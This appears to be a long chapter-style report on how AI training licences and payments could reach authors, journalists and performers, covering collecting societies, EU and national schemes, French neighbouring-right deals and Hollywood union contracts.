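The even split in the Anthropic settlement followed a common clause in publishing contracts. A university that photocopies a chapter usually has no contract with the chapter's author. It pays a collecting society instead, under rules set partly by statute and partly by votes of the society's members. Several societies now offer licences to AI companies, and some governments have considered imposing such licences by law.

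### From the licence fee to the author

Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management* (2026), by an American licensing body, gives the example of a radio station that broadcasts hundreds of songs a day, each with several owners. Neither the station nor the owners could manage that many contracts. A society replaces them with five steps:

1. Each rightsholder gives the society a mandate to license certain uses of her work.
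2. The society sets a tariff, such as a fee per student or a percentage of a station's revenue, and sells permission to use everything it represents.
3. Licensees report what they used, or the society takes a sample.
4. The society deducts its costs, and often a further sum for social or cultural purposes.
5. It divides the rest under a distribution plan and holds money for people it cannot find.

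Sampling saves money but often leaves people whose work is seldom used unpaid. If a society examines a random 1 percent of broadcasts, a song played five times in a year has a 95 percent chance of missing the sample and earning nothing. If the song appears once, the society credits it with 100 plays, so the average payment is still right.

The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which represents writers in Britain, runs at low cost. It took a 6 percent commission in the year to March 2025, when it collected £45.2 million and paid out £47.4 million, according to its *Review of the Year 2024-2025* (2025). Its main payment split more than £35 million among over 111,000 writers, or about £315 each on average.

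The money may pass through more than one society. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells British licences for copying text. Its two members are ALCS and Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which represents publishers. Suppose an AI company paid the CLA £1 million, and the CLA kept 10 percent and divided the rest equally between its members. ALCS would receive £450,000, keep its 6 percent and pay writers £423,000. The writers' pass-through share would be 42.3 percent, mostly because half the money after the CLA's cut would go to publishers.

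AI training makes the third step much harder, because only the developer knows which works it used. The Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire on the Challenges facing Collective Management Organizations* (2025) summarises replies from 24 member states, many of which included answers from their societies. Most societies said that AI developers were reluctant to negotiate, and several respondents complained that developers would not disclose their training data. There was also no established way to price the works, though one suggestion was a share of the developer's net revenue, perhaps 30 percent.

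Even with an agreed price, the collecting society would still have to divide the money. Without usage data, it might base each share on past royalties, which would favour the people who already earn most.

### People who never joined

An extended collective licence covers both a collecting society's members and rightsholders who never joined. The idea emerged in Sweden in the early 1960s, driven by users who wanted one licence for everything, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Extended Collective Licensing for AI Training* (2024). A society that represents a substantial number of authors in a field first negotiates a licence with a user. The law then extends the licence's terms to similar works by everyone else in that field. Non-members have a right to payment on the same basis as members, and they can opt out.

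Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states set up such schemes where asking each rightsholder for permission would be "typically onerous and impractical". Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) points out that AI training fits that description well.

An extended licence could also give authors more leverage. In the example of a thousand similar people, even a bloc of 900 could not demand much, but an extended licence would let it offer the whole group's data at once. The company could still approach the other 100 separately, so the society would have less leverage than a bloc of all thousand.

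However, a society has less reason to search hard for outsiders when its own members can vote on what happens to the outsiders' unclaimed money. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 writers in a field belong to a society, and a licence brings in €1 million after costs, or €100 per writer. The society owes the outsiders €400,000. If only one in ten of them claims, it still holds €360,000. Under the EU's 2014 directive on collective management, a society that has tried to find the owners can declare such money non-distributable after three years. Its general assembly of members then decides what to do with it, within any limits in national law.

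### The dispute over publishers' shares

Many European countries let people make photocopies or private copies without permission and charge a levy on copying equipment in return. Reprobel, the Belgian society that collects this levy, asked Hewlett-Packard for €49.20 on each multifunction printer it sold. Belgian law gave half the proceeds to authors and half to publishers. Hewlett-Packard challenged the charge, and a Brussels court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the publishers' half was lawful.

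The argument for paying publishers was that photocopying reduces sales of books they have paid to edit and produce. In November 2015 the court ruled against them. EU law gives authors the right to control copying of their works and does not list publishers among the holders of that right. The levy compensates those holders for the harm copying does them, so any share paid to publishers leaves authors with less than they are due. A state could give publishers a share only if the publishers were required to let authors benefit from it, at least indirectly.

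In Germany, the legal author Martin Vogel had already sued VG Wort, which represents both writers and publishers. VG Wort paid publishers a flat share of its income, usually half for scholarly works and less for fiction. Vogel argued that it held the money in trust for the people whose rights had earned it, and that publishers had no such rights of their own. VG Wort defended the decades-old practice and pointed to the publishers' contribution to the works.

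The German Federal Court of Justice sided with Vogel in April 2016, holding that VG Wort could pay publishers only where authors had validly assigned their claims to those publishers. VG Wort then had to ask publishers to return payments going back to 2012, which press reports at the time put at around €100 million. Authors who wanted their publishers to keep the money could waive their claims.

Publishers lobbied successfully for a change in the law. Article 16 of the 2019 copyright directive lets member states entitle a publisher to a share of this compensation if the author has transferred or licensed rights to it. Germany used this option in 2021, but gave authors at least two-thirds unless the collecting society adopts a different rule. Of every €100 that VG Wort distributed for a scholarly book, the author was due €50 before the ruling and €100 after it (unless she had assigned or waived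 her claim), and has normally been due about €67 since 2021.

Publishers did much the same work throughout, so the legality of their share is a poor test of capture. Some payment for editing and production was reasonable. The stronger complaint is that VG Wort applied a flat rate that individual authors had not agreed to and publishers never had to justify by their costs. One author's lawsuit stopped the practice after the society's members and its regulator had failed to do so. Belgium's equal split ended because a printer manufacturer wanted to avoid a levy.

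Article 16 would also matter for AI if the EU let companies train on works without consent in return for a statutory payment. Member states could then let publishers claim a share of that payment on the basis of contracts authors had signed long before.

### Five schemes for AI

Rightsholders can decide whether to take part in the societies' AI licences, whereas the Spanish and Indian governments proposed licences that would apply to people who had never agreed to them.

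| Scheme | Who governs it | Who gets paid | Who may refuse | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK generative AI licence | The CLA, through the authors' and publishers' societies | Publishers, and authors through ALCS | Publishers choose the works and uses | Open to publishers since March |
| Stim, the Swedish music society | Its members' general meeting | Songwriters and music publishers | Each creator, work by work | In operation since 2025 |
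| GEMA, the German music society | Composers, lyricists and music publishers | The same three groups | Members who withdraw their AI rights | Terms on offer since 2024 |
| India's single royalty body | Collecting societies | Owners of registered works | Nobody | Proposal |
| Spain's extended licence | Collecting societies with state authorisation | Members and outsiders | Anyone, by opting out | Withdrawn in January 2025 |

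### Publishers opt in first in Britain

*PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025), from ALPSP, an association of scholarly publishers, announced in April 2025 that the British licence would be available in the third quarter of that year. The licence is meant to cover training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of material) and systems that fetch text to answer a question. Tobitt's *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (2026) reports that PLS did not begin asking publishers to opt in until March 2026, when the CLA was in early discussions with AI companies. In autumn 2026, PLS's *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) still described collective licensing as "a possible route" for publishers.

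The societies have a good case that somebody needs to do this work. The CLA told a UK Parliament committee that a wide group of creators and rightsholders could not yet reach the AI licensing market. Tom West, PLS's chief executive, told Tobitt that AI companies would find it hard to source niche content from many separate owners. He added that these companies often complain about the difficulty of clearing permissions, which the societies have been doing for 40 years.

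The scheme gives publishers a clearer role than authors. Four publishers' trade associations own PLS, and publishers decide which works to include and for which uses. *AI and Publishing*, by the law firm Wiggin, describes the revenue as going back to publishers. CLA's *Generative AI Solution* refers authors who want to know more to ALCS, which helped develop the licence and promises to reward writers who choose to take part.

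Our writer would want to know what share she would receive, and whether her publisher could include her book against her wishes. The publisher needs her agreement if she has kept the AI rights, as HarperCollins's authors generally had. If she has transferred them, whether she can keep her book out depends on the scheme's rules.

ALCS bases its mandate partly on a 2024 survey that drew more than 13,500 responses, from roughly a tenth of its members. Its chief executive wrote that 81 percent of members "support collective licensing for AI", but the survey question was narrower. The Bookseller's *ALCS launches AI report in Parliament of 13,500 authors showing major concerns* reports that 81 percent would support a licence if ALCS managed to secure one, and 72 percent expected to be able to opt out. Self-Publishing Advice notes that only half supported licensing agreements in general, and suggests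 that many of the rest were being pragmatic. Members of a body that collects licence fees are also more likely than other writers to favour licences. ALCS has a mandate to negotiate, but a weaker one to include anybody's work without asking again, particularly since 91 percent wanted to be asked for permission.

The CLA has moved faster to license a smaller use. Since May 2025, its business licence has let employees put works from participating publishers into prompts for AI tools, but it forbids using them to train a model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*. Employers already buy this licence, so the CLA could add the permission without an AI company's agreement.

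Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the British government dropped its plan to let AI companies train on any work whose owner had not opted out, and said it no longer had a preferred option. Training without a licence in Britain therefore remains legally risky, which may push developers towards a deal.

### Song by song in Sweden

Stim launched its AI licence in September 2025. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* calls it the first between a music rights society and an AI company. The first licensee is Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users produce covers and AI-generated compositions. Another start-up, Sureel, supplies the system that attributes AI music to the songs it draws on, which would give Stim the usage data that other societies lack. Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden's STIM has launched the world's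 first AI license* says Stim deliberately kept the launch small.

Stim's members voted in 2026 to create a separate category of AI rights. The category has covered all affiliated creators by default since June 1, but Stim (2026) explains that a song enters an AI licence only if its creator approves that song. Stim still monitors the rights of creators who approve no songs. Creators can also remove the whole category from Stim and manage those rights another way.

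Of the five schemes, Stim's gives individuals the most control. It avoids the usual choice between licensing the work of creators who don't respond and leaving them unrepresented. But song-by-song approval produces a smaller catalogue, and busy or poorly informed creators may never approve anything. Kluwer Copyright Blog likewise objects that voluntary schemes in general miss the small creators most at risk from AI and cannot offer developers complete coverage.

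Songfox's licence is also weak evidence that a large AI company would accept these terms. A company that trains on recordings also needs rights that Stim cannot license, because Stim represents songwriters, not record labels.

### A price and a lawsuit in Germany

In September 2024, GEMA published its terms, asking AI companies for 30 percent of the net income from their music services, plus a share of later income from the generated music. It also sued OpenAI. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) reports that a Munich court ruled in that case that ChatGPT infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in the model and by reproducing them in its answers.

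The ruling gives GEMA leverage over companies whose models have memorised its members' lyrics, but GEMA cannot veto all training because the EU has an exception for text and data mining. Hollich also lists *Like Company v. Google*, an EU case whose outcome was that this exception covers training, though outputs may still infringe. A European society can therefore charge for training only where somebody has validly reserved the rights. In the Council's survey, several respondents were confused about who has the authority to reserve them. Some large societies had opted out for all their members, while smaller ones said they had no mandate on AI.

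Societies may also be selling permission that buyers do not need. Viveca Still, a legal adviser in Finland's Ministry of Finance, asks in *Licensing works for AI* (Lov & Data, 2026) whether Nordic societies break EU law when their AI licences cover uses that a copyright exception already allows. A society that charges for such uses benefits its members at the licensee's expense, so it isn't capturing anything from the members. But it may breach its duty to license fairly, and buyers might stop paying once they learn which uses are free.

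### Spain's decree and its opponents

The Spanish government presented a draft decree on November 19, 2024 that would have let collecting societies license works for general-purpose AI models on behalf of both members and non-members. The culture minister suspended it on January 29, 2025, after opposition from across the cultural sector. Bustamante (2025), in *Interruption of adoption of draft royal decree*, describes fears that the decree threatened copyright or reflected interference by technology companies.

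The European Writers' Council's *EWC supports its Spanish Members against abusive AI training* (2025) reports a survey in which half of the authors did not want to license their works for AI. An opt-out would protect these authors only if they heard about the scheme in time, and perhaps not even then. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, the draft gave developers ten working days to stop using a work after its owner opted out, but did not explain how they could do so once a model had trained on it.

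Under the mining exception, a developer can already train for free on works whose owners have not opted out, so it does not need a licence for them. It would therefore need a national extended licence only for works whose authors had opted out of free mining. An author who wanted no AI training at all would then have to opt out a second time, from the licence. A licence granted in Spain would also have no effect in France or Germany unless the EU created a common scheme.

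### Payment without a right to refuse

In India, a government committee recommended in December 2025 that AI developers should have a right to train on all copyrighted works they can lawfully access, with no opt-out for rightsholders. Developers would pay a fixed percentage of their global gross revenue once they commercialised a model, according to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI copyright licensing* (2025). The money would go to a new central body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), which would pass it to collecting societies for distribution.

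A licence set by law would cover companies that now refuse to negotiate, and it could pay people whom no publisher or platform would bother to include. But it would remove the collecting societies' only threat, which is to refuse a licence. The state would have to get the price right, because neither authors nor their representatives could reject a bad one.

CRCAT would also put another intermediary between the AI company and the author. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the plan, asks why the committee goes so far "to incentivise an intermediary, and not an author". It points out that only registered works would earn money. An author who never registered would lose the right to refuse and receive nothing in return. Unregistered authors in the Anthropic settlement were better off because they kept their claims.

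Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, sat on the committee but dissented, recommending a mining exception with an opt-out, according to Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*. Authors could then refuse but would have no guaranteed payment, whereas the majority's plan would guarantee payment but not let them refuse. The committee's proposal has not become law. Hollich lists an Indian ruling, in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI, that training is fair dealing and so needs no permission. If the ruling stands, Indian authors could expect payment for training only through new legislation or a voluntary deal.

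In Europe, Nicola Lucchi's 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee favoured a statutory payment for AI training. Kluwer Copyright Blog sets out the main legal objection. International copyright law allows exceptions only in certain special cases, where they don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. A statutory licence for training alone might pass this test, since a single work earns very little within a huge dataset. But developers would gain little certainty, because they would still be liable whenever a model reproduced a memorised passage. A licence broad enough to cover outputs would probably fail the test, because it would compete with authors' sales.

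The Parliament did not follow the study. Its resolution of March 10, 2026 called for voluntary collective licences in each sector, full disclosure by AI providers and a presumption of infringement where they fail to disclose. These measures would strengthen the societies' position while leaving authors free to refuse.

The European Commission was still consulting on copyright in November 2026. In its contribution to that consultation, *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), the digital policy group Open Future argues that licensing can't cover most of the content in training data and proposes a collective payment instead. The proposal builds on a call by Mistral, a French AI company, for a European levy on content. A levy would cost Mistral money, but the company wouldn't have to seek permission.

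### How well the EU's 2014 rules work

All the European schemes rely on societies behaving well, which the 2014 directive is supposed to ensure. A society must hold a general assembly of its members at least once a year. The assembly appoints the directors and decides how to distribute money and what the society may deduct. Deductions must be reasonable, and management fees cannot exceed documented costs. Members can withdraw their rights, and the society can require no more than six months' notice. The society must normally pay out within nine months of the end of the financial year, and it must publish an annual report on its income, costs and payments.

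The directive weakens the right to vote by letting states allow societies to restrict it according to length of membership or earnings. GEMA reserves full membership largely for people who have earned a minimum amount through it, and other members vote through delegates. The Council's survey found that societies organised as associations rarely offer electronic voting because they find it complicated. In March 2025, ALCS, which follows Britain's version of these rules, described only four of its nine listed directors as elected. Stim's members, however, decided the terms on which it would handle their AI rights, although its board drafted the proposal.

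The rules on money have had mixed results. Several states cap operating costs at between 15 and 20 percent of revenue, far above ALCS's 6 percent. A low cap could force small or new societies out of business, because they have to spread their costs over less income. Where authorities found breaches, the most common included:

- inefficient distribution, including too little effort to find the people entitled to money
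- excessive deductions for operating costs
- excessive deductions for social, educational and cultural purposes
- late reports.

The failure to find rightsholders is particularly worrying for extended licences, which depend on societies paying people who have never contacted them.

Annual reports don't always expose these problems. Regulators told the Council about inconsistent figures, missing comparisons with earlier years and "superficial explanations that mask certain management failings".

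Penalties for breaches ranged from €800 to €880,000, but many states had never imposed one. Two had never carried out an audit, and one of them said it saw no need because no rightsholder had complained. Few authors could tell from a royalty statement whether they had grounds to complain. Spain adopted the directive two years late, and did so partly to avoid an EU penalty (Cámara Águila, 2018, *Adoption of Royal Decree-Law transposing the Collective Management Directive*).

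The lack of penalties could also mean that most societies obey the rules. Several states said they had seen no breaches, and many thought a warning was usually enough. But these governments were describing their own supervision, so their admissions of problems are more reliable than their reports of finding none.

The directive also requires licensees to tell societies which works they used. This helps only after an AI company has accepted a licence, so the society has to agree a price without knowing how much the company relied on its members' work.

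## Bargaining by unions, guilds and news publishers

Collecting societies mostly license works that already exist. Unions can also withhold their members' future work, and they bargain over matters besides price, such as whether a studio may make a digital copy of an actor. But most people whose writing or data trains AI don't belong to a union.

### A proposal to extend bargaining

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that almost anyone who produces information should be able to bargain collectively. Producers in a field would pool their rights, appoint a representative and try to block every other way an AI company could get the material. The representative would negotiate pay, limits on how the company uses the data, and reports on that use. A union, online community, nonprofit or firm could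 be the representative. Vincent and colleagues don't explain how producers would choose a representative or remove a bad one.

The proposal depends on several technical tools. A buyer can't judge information without seeing it, but has less reason to pay after seeing it. Escrow could help by having a third party hold the data while both sides inspect and value it. Other software would track where each item came from.

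Producers also need to know what their data is worth. One method compares a model trained with the data to a model trained without it. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of medical questions correctly when trained with a group of journals and 74 percent without them. The journals can bargain over that six-point difference. Removing a single article would probably make no measurable difference, so Vincent's newsletter post *How collective bargaining for information, public AI, and HCI research all fit together* recommends valuing data by the group. A group value helps the representative negotiate, but members can't use it to check whether the representative divided the money fairly.

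Competition law is the main legal obstacle, because it normally treats price agreements between rival sellers as illegal price-fixing. American law exempts employees who bargain through a union, but it generally treats self-employed authors, including our nonfiction writer, as separate businesses. The Authors Guild can advise her and join her in suing. But if it organised its members to refuse any licence under $5,000, AI companies could accuse them of running a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators to create a safe harbour, a rule stating that such joint bargaining is legal.

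The paper proposes few safeguards against representatives who serve themselves. It calls the representatives "trusted" and assumes that they "are not aiming simply to maximize power or wealth". A footnote concedes that organised workers could create "labor cartel" conditions, but a cartel mainly harms buyers, not its own members. Slides from EAAMO Bridges, a research network, come closer to the problem by warning that bargaining intermediaries "may in turn become digital monopolists". A safe harbour could increase this risk, because if one representative could legally set prices for a whole sector, unhappy members might have no rival to join.

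*Sectoral Data Bargaining*, from RadicalxChange, where Prewitt works, adds a right for every individual to opt out of the intermediary. This protects people who object to AI training but does much less for those who want a fairer share of the money, because a large bloc loses almost nothing when one member leaves. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes hypothetical coalitions with strong fiduciary duties, or legal obligations to put members' interests first, so a cheated member would at least have grounds to sue.

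Vincent and colleagues' project page lists Reddit's data licensing as a sign that this kind of bargaining is already emerging. But Reddit's users never appointed the company to represent them, so the proposal needs a stricter test of who counts as a representative.

### Employers at the table

In October 2026 more than 40 news publishers, including the New York Times and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), joined a coalition called SPUR. It now has over 80 members in more than 20 countries (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *NYT, AFP and The Economist join SPUR coalition on AI content use*). The coalition wants common standards for AI licensing deals (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Common standards raise fewer competition problems than a common price. But SPUR's members are publishers, so journalists gain only if their employers pass on some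 of the benefit.

Australia and Canada have tried to strengthen publishers by law, although both laws targeted search and social media companies rather than AI developers.

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 lets the government designate a platform, which must then bargain with news businesses. If talks fail, each side submits a final offer and an arbitrator picks one of them. An extreme offer is likely to lose, which pushes both sides towards a reasonable figure. The government did not designate anyone at first, because the threat of designation was enough to get Google and Meta to sign more than 30 deals. Rod Sims, then head of the competition regulator, valued the deals at over A$200 million a year.

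The Australian code did not require publishers to share the money with journalists, and the contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of it reached them. Some of the money paid for new jobs. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation, for example, said it used the money to hire more than 50 regional journalists. This helped the new hires and their readers, but it did not pay existing reporters for articles they had already written. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals.

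After Canada passed its Online News Act in 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there instead of paying for it. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption from the Act's bargaining process. A nonprofit divides this money among news businesses, largely according to how many hours their journalists work, with caps on what broadcasters can receive. This gives publishers some reason to keep their reporters. Under the Act, an appropriate portion of the money should support news production, but individual journalists have no claim to any of it.

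American publishers sought a similar law, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would have let them bargain jointly without breaking competition law. The NewsGuild, the main union for American newspaper journalists, backed the bill only when it directed 70 percent of the revenue to journalists, according to its *In France, AI profits go to reporters*. Congress never passed the bill. The union's condition would be sensible for any exemption of this kind, because publishers are most willing to accept a fixed share for journalists while they still need something from lawmakers.

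### How French journalists got a quarter

Since October 2019, French law has given press publishers a "neighbouring right", which entitles them to payment when online platforms use their articles. The law also entitles journalists to an "appropriate and equitable" share of that payment. Each employer negotiates the share with its unions, and if they fail to agree, either side can go to a state commission, which can set the share.

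AFP was the first media company to sign such an agreement. One of its unions, SNJ-CGT (2022), announced that every journalist, including freelancers and local staff, would receive at least €275 a year. The flat sum later looked like a mistake because it did not rise with AFP's income. By March 2026, SNJ-CGT (2026) wanted a percentage instead, complained that the new offers were lower than the 2022 deal, and demanded to see AFP's contracts with the platforms.

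Le Monde's journalists did better. Staff journalists now share 25 percent of the revenue from the newspaper's deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta through a yearly bonus, according to Brooker (2026), in *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive*. Nieman Lab's *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists* reports that the share has no ceiling. Le Monde already shared revenue with journalists under its neighbouring-rights deals with Facebook and Google, and it did the same when it signed with OpenAI in March 2024 and with Perplexity and Meta in 2025. The newsroom has about 570 staff, so an equal split would give each of them about €440 for every €1 million of AI revenue.

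What the 25 percent applies to is less clear. In its 2024 announcement, Le Monde promised the newsroom a portion of the neighbouring-rights money, which was only part of what OpenAI would pay. If an AI company pays €10 million and the contract labels €4 million of it as neighbouring rights, journalists would receive €1 million if the 25 percent applies only to that part, and €2.5 million if it applies to the whole payment. The publisher and the AI company write the contract, so they can reduce the amount journalists receive by labelling less of the payment as neighbouring rights. Brooker's account suggests that Le Monde now applies the 25 percent to all of the revenue.

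Unions elsewhere in France have fought over both the percentage and the money it applies to:

| Employer | What a union asked for | Outcome | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publihebdos, a publisher of local news | 30% of all licence income | 22.5% of neighbouring-rights income | Two other unions, then a staff vote |
| Elo Presse, a trade magazine publisher | 50% | 25%, including settlement money from Google | The state commission |
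| France Télévisions, the public broadcaster | 50% | Left to an authors' society to negotiate | Four unions and management |

The commission's *Décision n° 2026/04* (2026) shows how slow the process can be for a small newsroom. A union at Elo Presse asked the commission for help in January 2025, complaining that management had sent a negotiator with no power to decide and later "forgot" a meeting. In April 2026 the commission adopted the 25 percent that management had proposed, but rejected management's request to leave out the money from Google. The ruling gives no calculation for the figure.

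Elo Presse also could not see the contracts that determined its income from the platforms. Its collecting society negotiates with the platforms, keeps the terms confidential and sends the publisher a statement of what it is owed. The union was therefore bargaining for a share of a sum that neither side could verify.

A quarter seems to be becoming the customary rate. A French parliamentary committee adopted *Amendement n° AC7*, by Taillé-Polian, Bonnet and colleagues, which would make it the legal minimum. A fixed minimum would spare small newsrooms much of this negotiation, though employers might treat it as the most they need to offer. According to the explanatory note to another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, there are few agreements because journalists have difficulty finding out what publishers earn.

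### What American newsrooms have won

American newspapers usually own their staff's articles outright, and reporters have no neighbouring right. Nieman Lab reports that most newsroom unions have never seen the terms of their employers' AI deals, let alone won a share of the revenue. By September 2025, the NewsGuild had AI protections in 43 contracts, including safeguards against job losses, labels on AI-generated content and committees on AI ethics. It accused management of "stonewalling" on money.

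These clauses can be enforced. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its union contract by introducing AI tools without the notice and human oversight the contract required. Unions at several McClatchy newspapers have filed grievances over a tool, powered by Anthropic's Claude, that repackages reporters' stories under their bylines. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the unions rely on clauses requiring advance notice of major technological changes. Such clauses give journalists a say over how their own newsroom uses AI, but they don't let a reporter stop the newspaper from licensing her articles for AI training.

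### Scripts, faces and replicas

Hollywood's writers have a similar problem, because studios usually own the scripts they commission. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. The contract also preserved the Guild's ability to challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI (law firm DLA Piper, 2023).

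According to WGA (2026), a new clause in the 2026 contract requires a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system to notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any pay for writers. The musicians' union is in court partly because record labels deny that they owe it any notice, so the notice requirement is a real gain. But the clause sets no fee and gives neither the Guild nor the writer a veto. It also appears not to cover a studio that trains its own system.

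Actors have firmer rights over digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a particular performer's voice or likeness. Under the 2023 contract of SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, a studio generally needs the performer's consent and must describe how it will use the replica. If the studio makes a replica during a job, it pays for the days the performer would otherwise have worked. The union sets these minimum terms, and each performer decides whether to accept. Critics pointed out that a studio can make consent a condition of hiring, which leaves an unknown actor with much less choice than a star.

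Synthetic performers, which do not copy any particular actor, are harder to control by consent. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract allows them only if they bring "significant additional value" to a production. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* explains that the producer must show this value compared with both a live actor and that actor's digital replica. The contract does not define the phrase, so how well it protects actors will depend heavily on how arbitrators interpret it. The union argues that the test, backed by arbitration, will limit synthetic performers to a handful of cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*.

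### The voice actors' objection

SAG-AFTRA has also made agreements directly with AI companies. In January 2024 it announced one with Replica Studios, which wanted to license digital copies of actors' voices to video game developers. The union said that "affected members" of its voice-acting community had approved the deal. Several prominent voice actors said publicly that they knew of nobody who had. Some also objected that their union was helping to build a cheaper substitute for them.

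The union replied that the agreement secured informed consent and fair pay. Members did not have to license their voices to Replica, and those who did could refuse to let them be used in new works. The union later signed similar agreements with other AI voice companies. Without such agreements, actors who wanted this work would have had to negotiate alone.

This addresses the complaint about consent better than the complaint about competition. Suppose a game needs 40 minor characters, and five actors license their voices for all of them. The 35 other actors who would have been hired lose the work. Each licence is voluntary, but like a data externality, it affects people who refused to take part. They could have protected themselves only by voting on whether the union should approve such licences at all.

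SAG-AFTRA does hold such votes for its main contracts. When SAG-AFTRA (2024) negotiated AI protections for television animation, it sent voting instructions to all eligible members the contract affected. The video game contract that members ratified in 2025, after a strike, lets performers suspend consent to new replica material during future strikes. Otherwise a studio could keep producing dialogue with the replicas of actors who had stopped work.

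### When the union is the gatekeeper

A union can seldom keep licence fees for itself, because employers usually pay the journalists or actors directly. Its power comes from choosing which demands to drop in negotiations. Members vote on whether to ratify the contract, but they can only accept or reject it as a whole.

The 2026 WGA contract was expected to add at least $321 million in contributions to the writers' health fund. Writers who thought the training clause was too weak could vote against it only by putting that money at risk. The contract passed with 90.4 percent of 4,738 votes, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). The vote is good evidence that writers preferred the contract to more negotiation or a strike, but weak evidence that they liked its AI terms.

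A contract can win a large majority of votes with the support of a small share of members. SAG-AFTRA (2023) reported 78.33 percent approval for that year's contract on a turnout of 38.15 percent, so about 30 percent of eligible members voted yes. In 2026, approval rose to 91.4 percent but turnout fell to 19.3 percent, so the share of eligible members voting yes fell to about 18 percent. Many members may not have voted because they were content or because they were sure of the result, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as widely expected. Still, Media City Groove (2026) reported that some members objected to the four-year term, which delays the next contract until 2030, because AI is changing so fast.

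At Publihebdos, two unions that did not represent a majority of staff signed the 22.5 percent agreement, and French law let them ask employees to approve it. A majority of those voting did so in December 2025. A third union, the SNJ, objected to the agreement's minimum payment of €30 for the whole period from October 2019 to the end of 2024, arguing that it would deprive some journalists of their share. In its *Décision n° 2026/02* (2026), the commission held that the approved agreement left it nothing to decide and that it had no power to judge whether the minimum was legal. The vote gave the agreement a clear mandate, but it also meant that the journalists who stood to lose could not get a ruling on their objection from the commission.

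At France Télévisions, four unions, including Force Ouvrière (FO), agreed in November 2025 that another intermediary, the authors' society Scam, would negotiate the journalists' percentage and distribute the money. Two FO bodies had already complained that management wanted to limit the share to 25 percent, and they maintained their complaint after the agreement. The commission's *Décision n° 2026/01* (2026) declared the complaint inadmissible because all the unions, including FO, had signed. Scam was a practical choice because it already held the records needed to divide the payments. But a journalist who dislikes the percentage now has to persuade the society as well as the union.

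Union members can vote out leaders who negotiate a bad contract. American law requires national unions to elect their officers at least every five years, and SAG-AFTRA elects its president every two. But members weigh wages, pensions and personalities as well as AI when they vote, and the election usually comes after the contract has taken effect. Freelancers outside the union have no vote, even when their own contracts are modeled on the union's.

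Leaders may also have good reasons to depart from what members want. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models workers whose know-how can train their employer's AI. The workers prefer to own their data individually, but each sale strengthens the employer's position against the others and can leave all the workers worse off. Collective ownership gives the best result. A union that stopped members from selling separately would override their wishes, possibly to their benefit, and they would have to trust it to share the gains.

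## Data trusts, data cooperatives and data unions

In a data trust, a trustee controls people's data rights and has a legal duty to act in their interest, so one dissatisfied member can take the trustee to court even if she has no vote. Labor union members, by contrast, can vote out their leaders but can seldom sue them for accepting a weak contract. Data cooperatives rely mainly on voting, while data unions concentrate on bargaining with buyers.

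Organisations use these names loosely. *In Trust, Data* (Porcaro, 2021) traces "data trust" to a 2004 paper by the legal scholar Lilian Edwards and criticises its use as a catch-all for arrangements that may not involve trust law. A 2017 review for the British government, for instance, used it for standard terms under which organisations could share data with AI developers. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) gives the example of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that set up a data trust to manage its patients' data.

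### Control, votes and exit

In their stricter forms, the three differ as follows:

| | Data trust | Data cooperative | Data union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the data | Trustees, under the terms of the trust | Members, who own the organisation | Members, who let the union negotiate |
| Duty owed | Undivided loyalty | Loyalty to members, under law and bylaws | Whatever the membership contract promises |
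| Who votes | Nobody, unless the terms provide for it | Usually one vote per member | Varies; sometimes one vote per token |
| How a member leaves | Withdraws her rights or switches trusts | Removes her data | Ends the union's mandate |

Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, imagine many competing trusts that people could move between. One might give data freely to medical researchers and another might seek the highest income. Trustees could charge for their work but could not otherwise profit from their position, which rules out the companies that collect the data as trustees. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal that online companies accept limited duties of loyalty to their users, because a company cannot be wholly loyal to users while maximising profits for its shareholders.

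*Data Cooperatives* (Hardjono and Pentland, 2019) models data cooperatives on credit unions, which are member-owned banks with almost 100 million members in the United States. Each member keeps her data in a personal store and can remove it or suspend access. Outsiders send an algorithm to the store, the cooperative checks that it is safe, and they receive only an aggregate answer. Ride-hailing drivers could use this to compare their earnings on similar routes.

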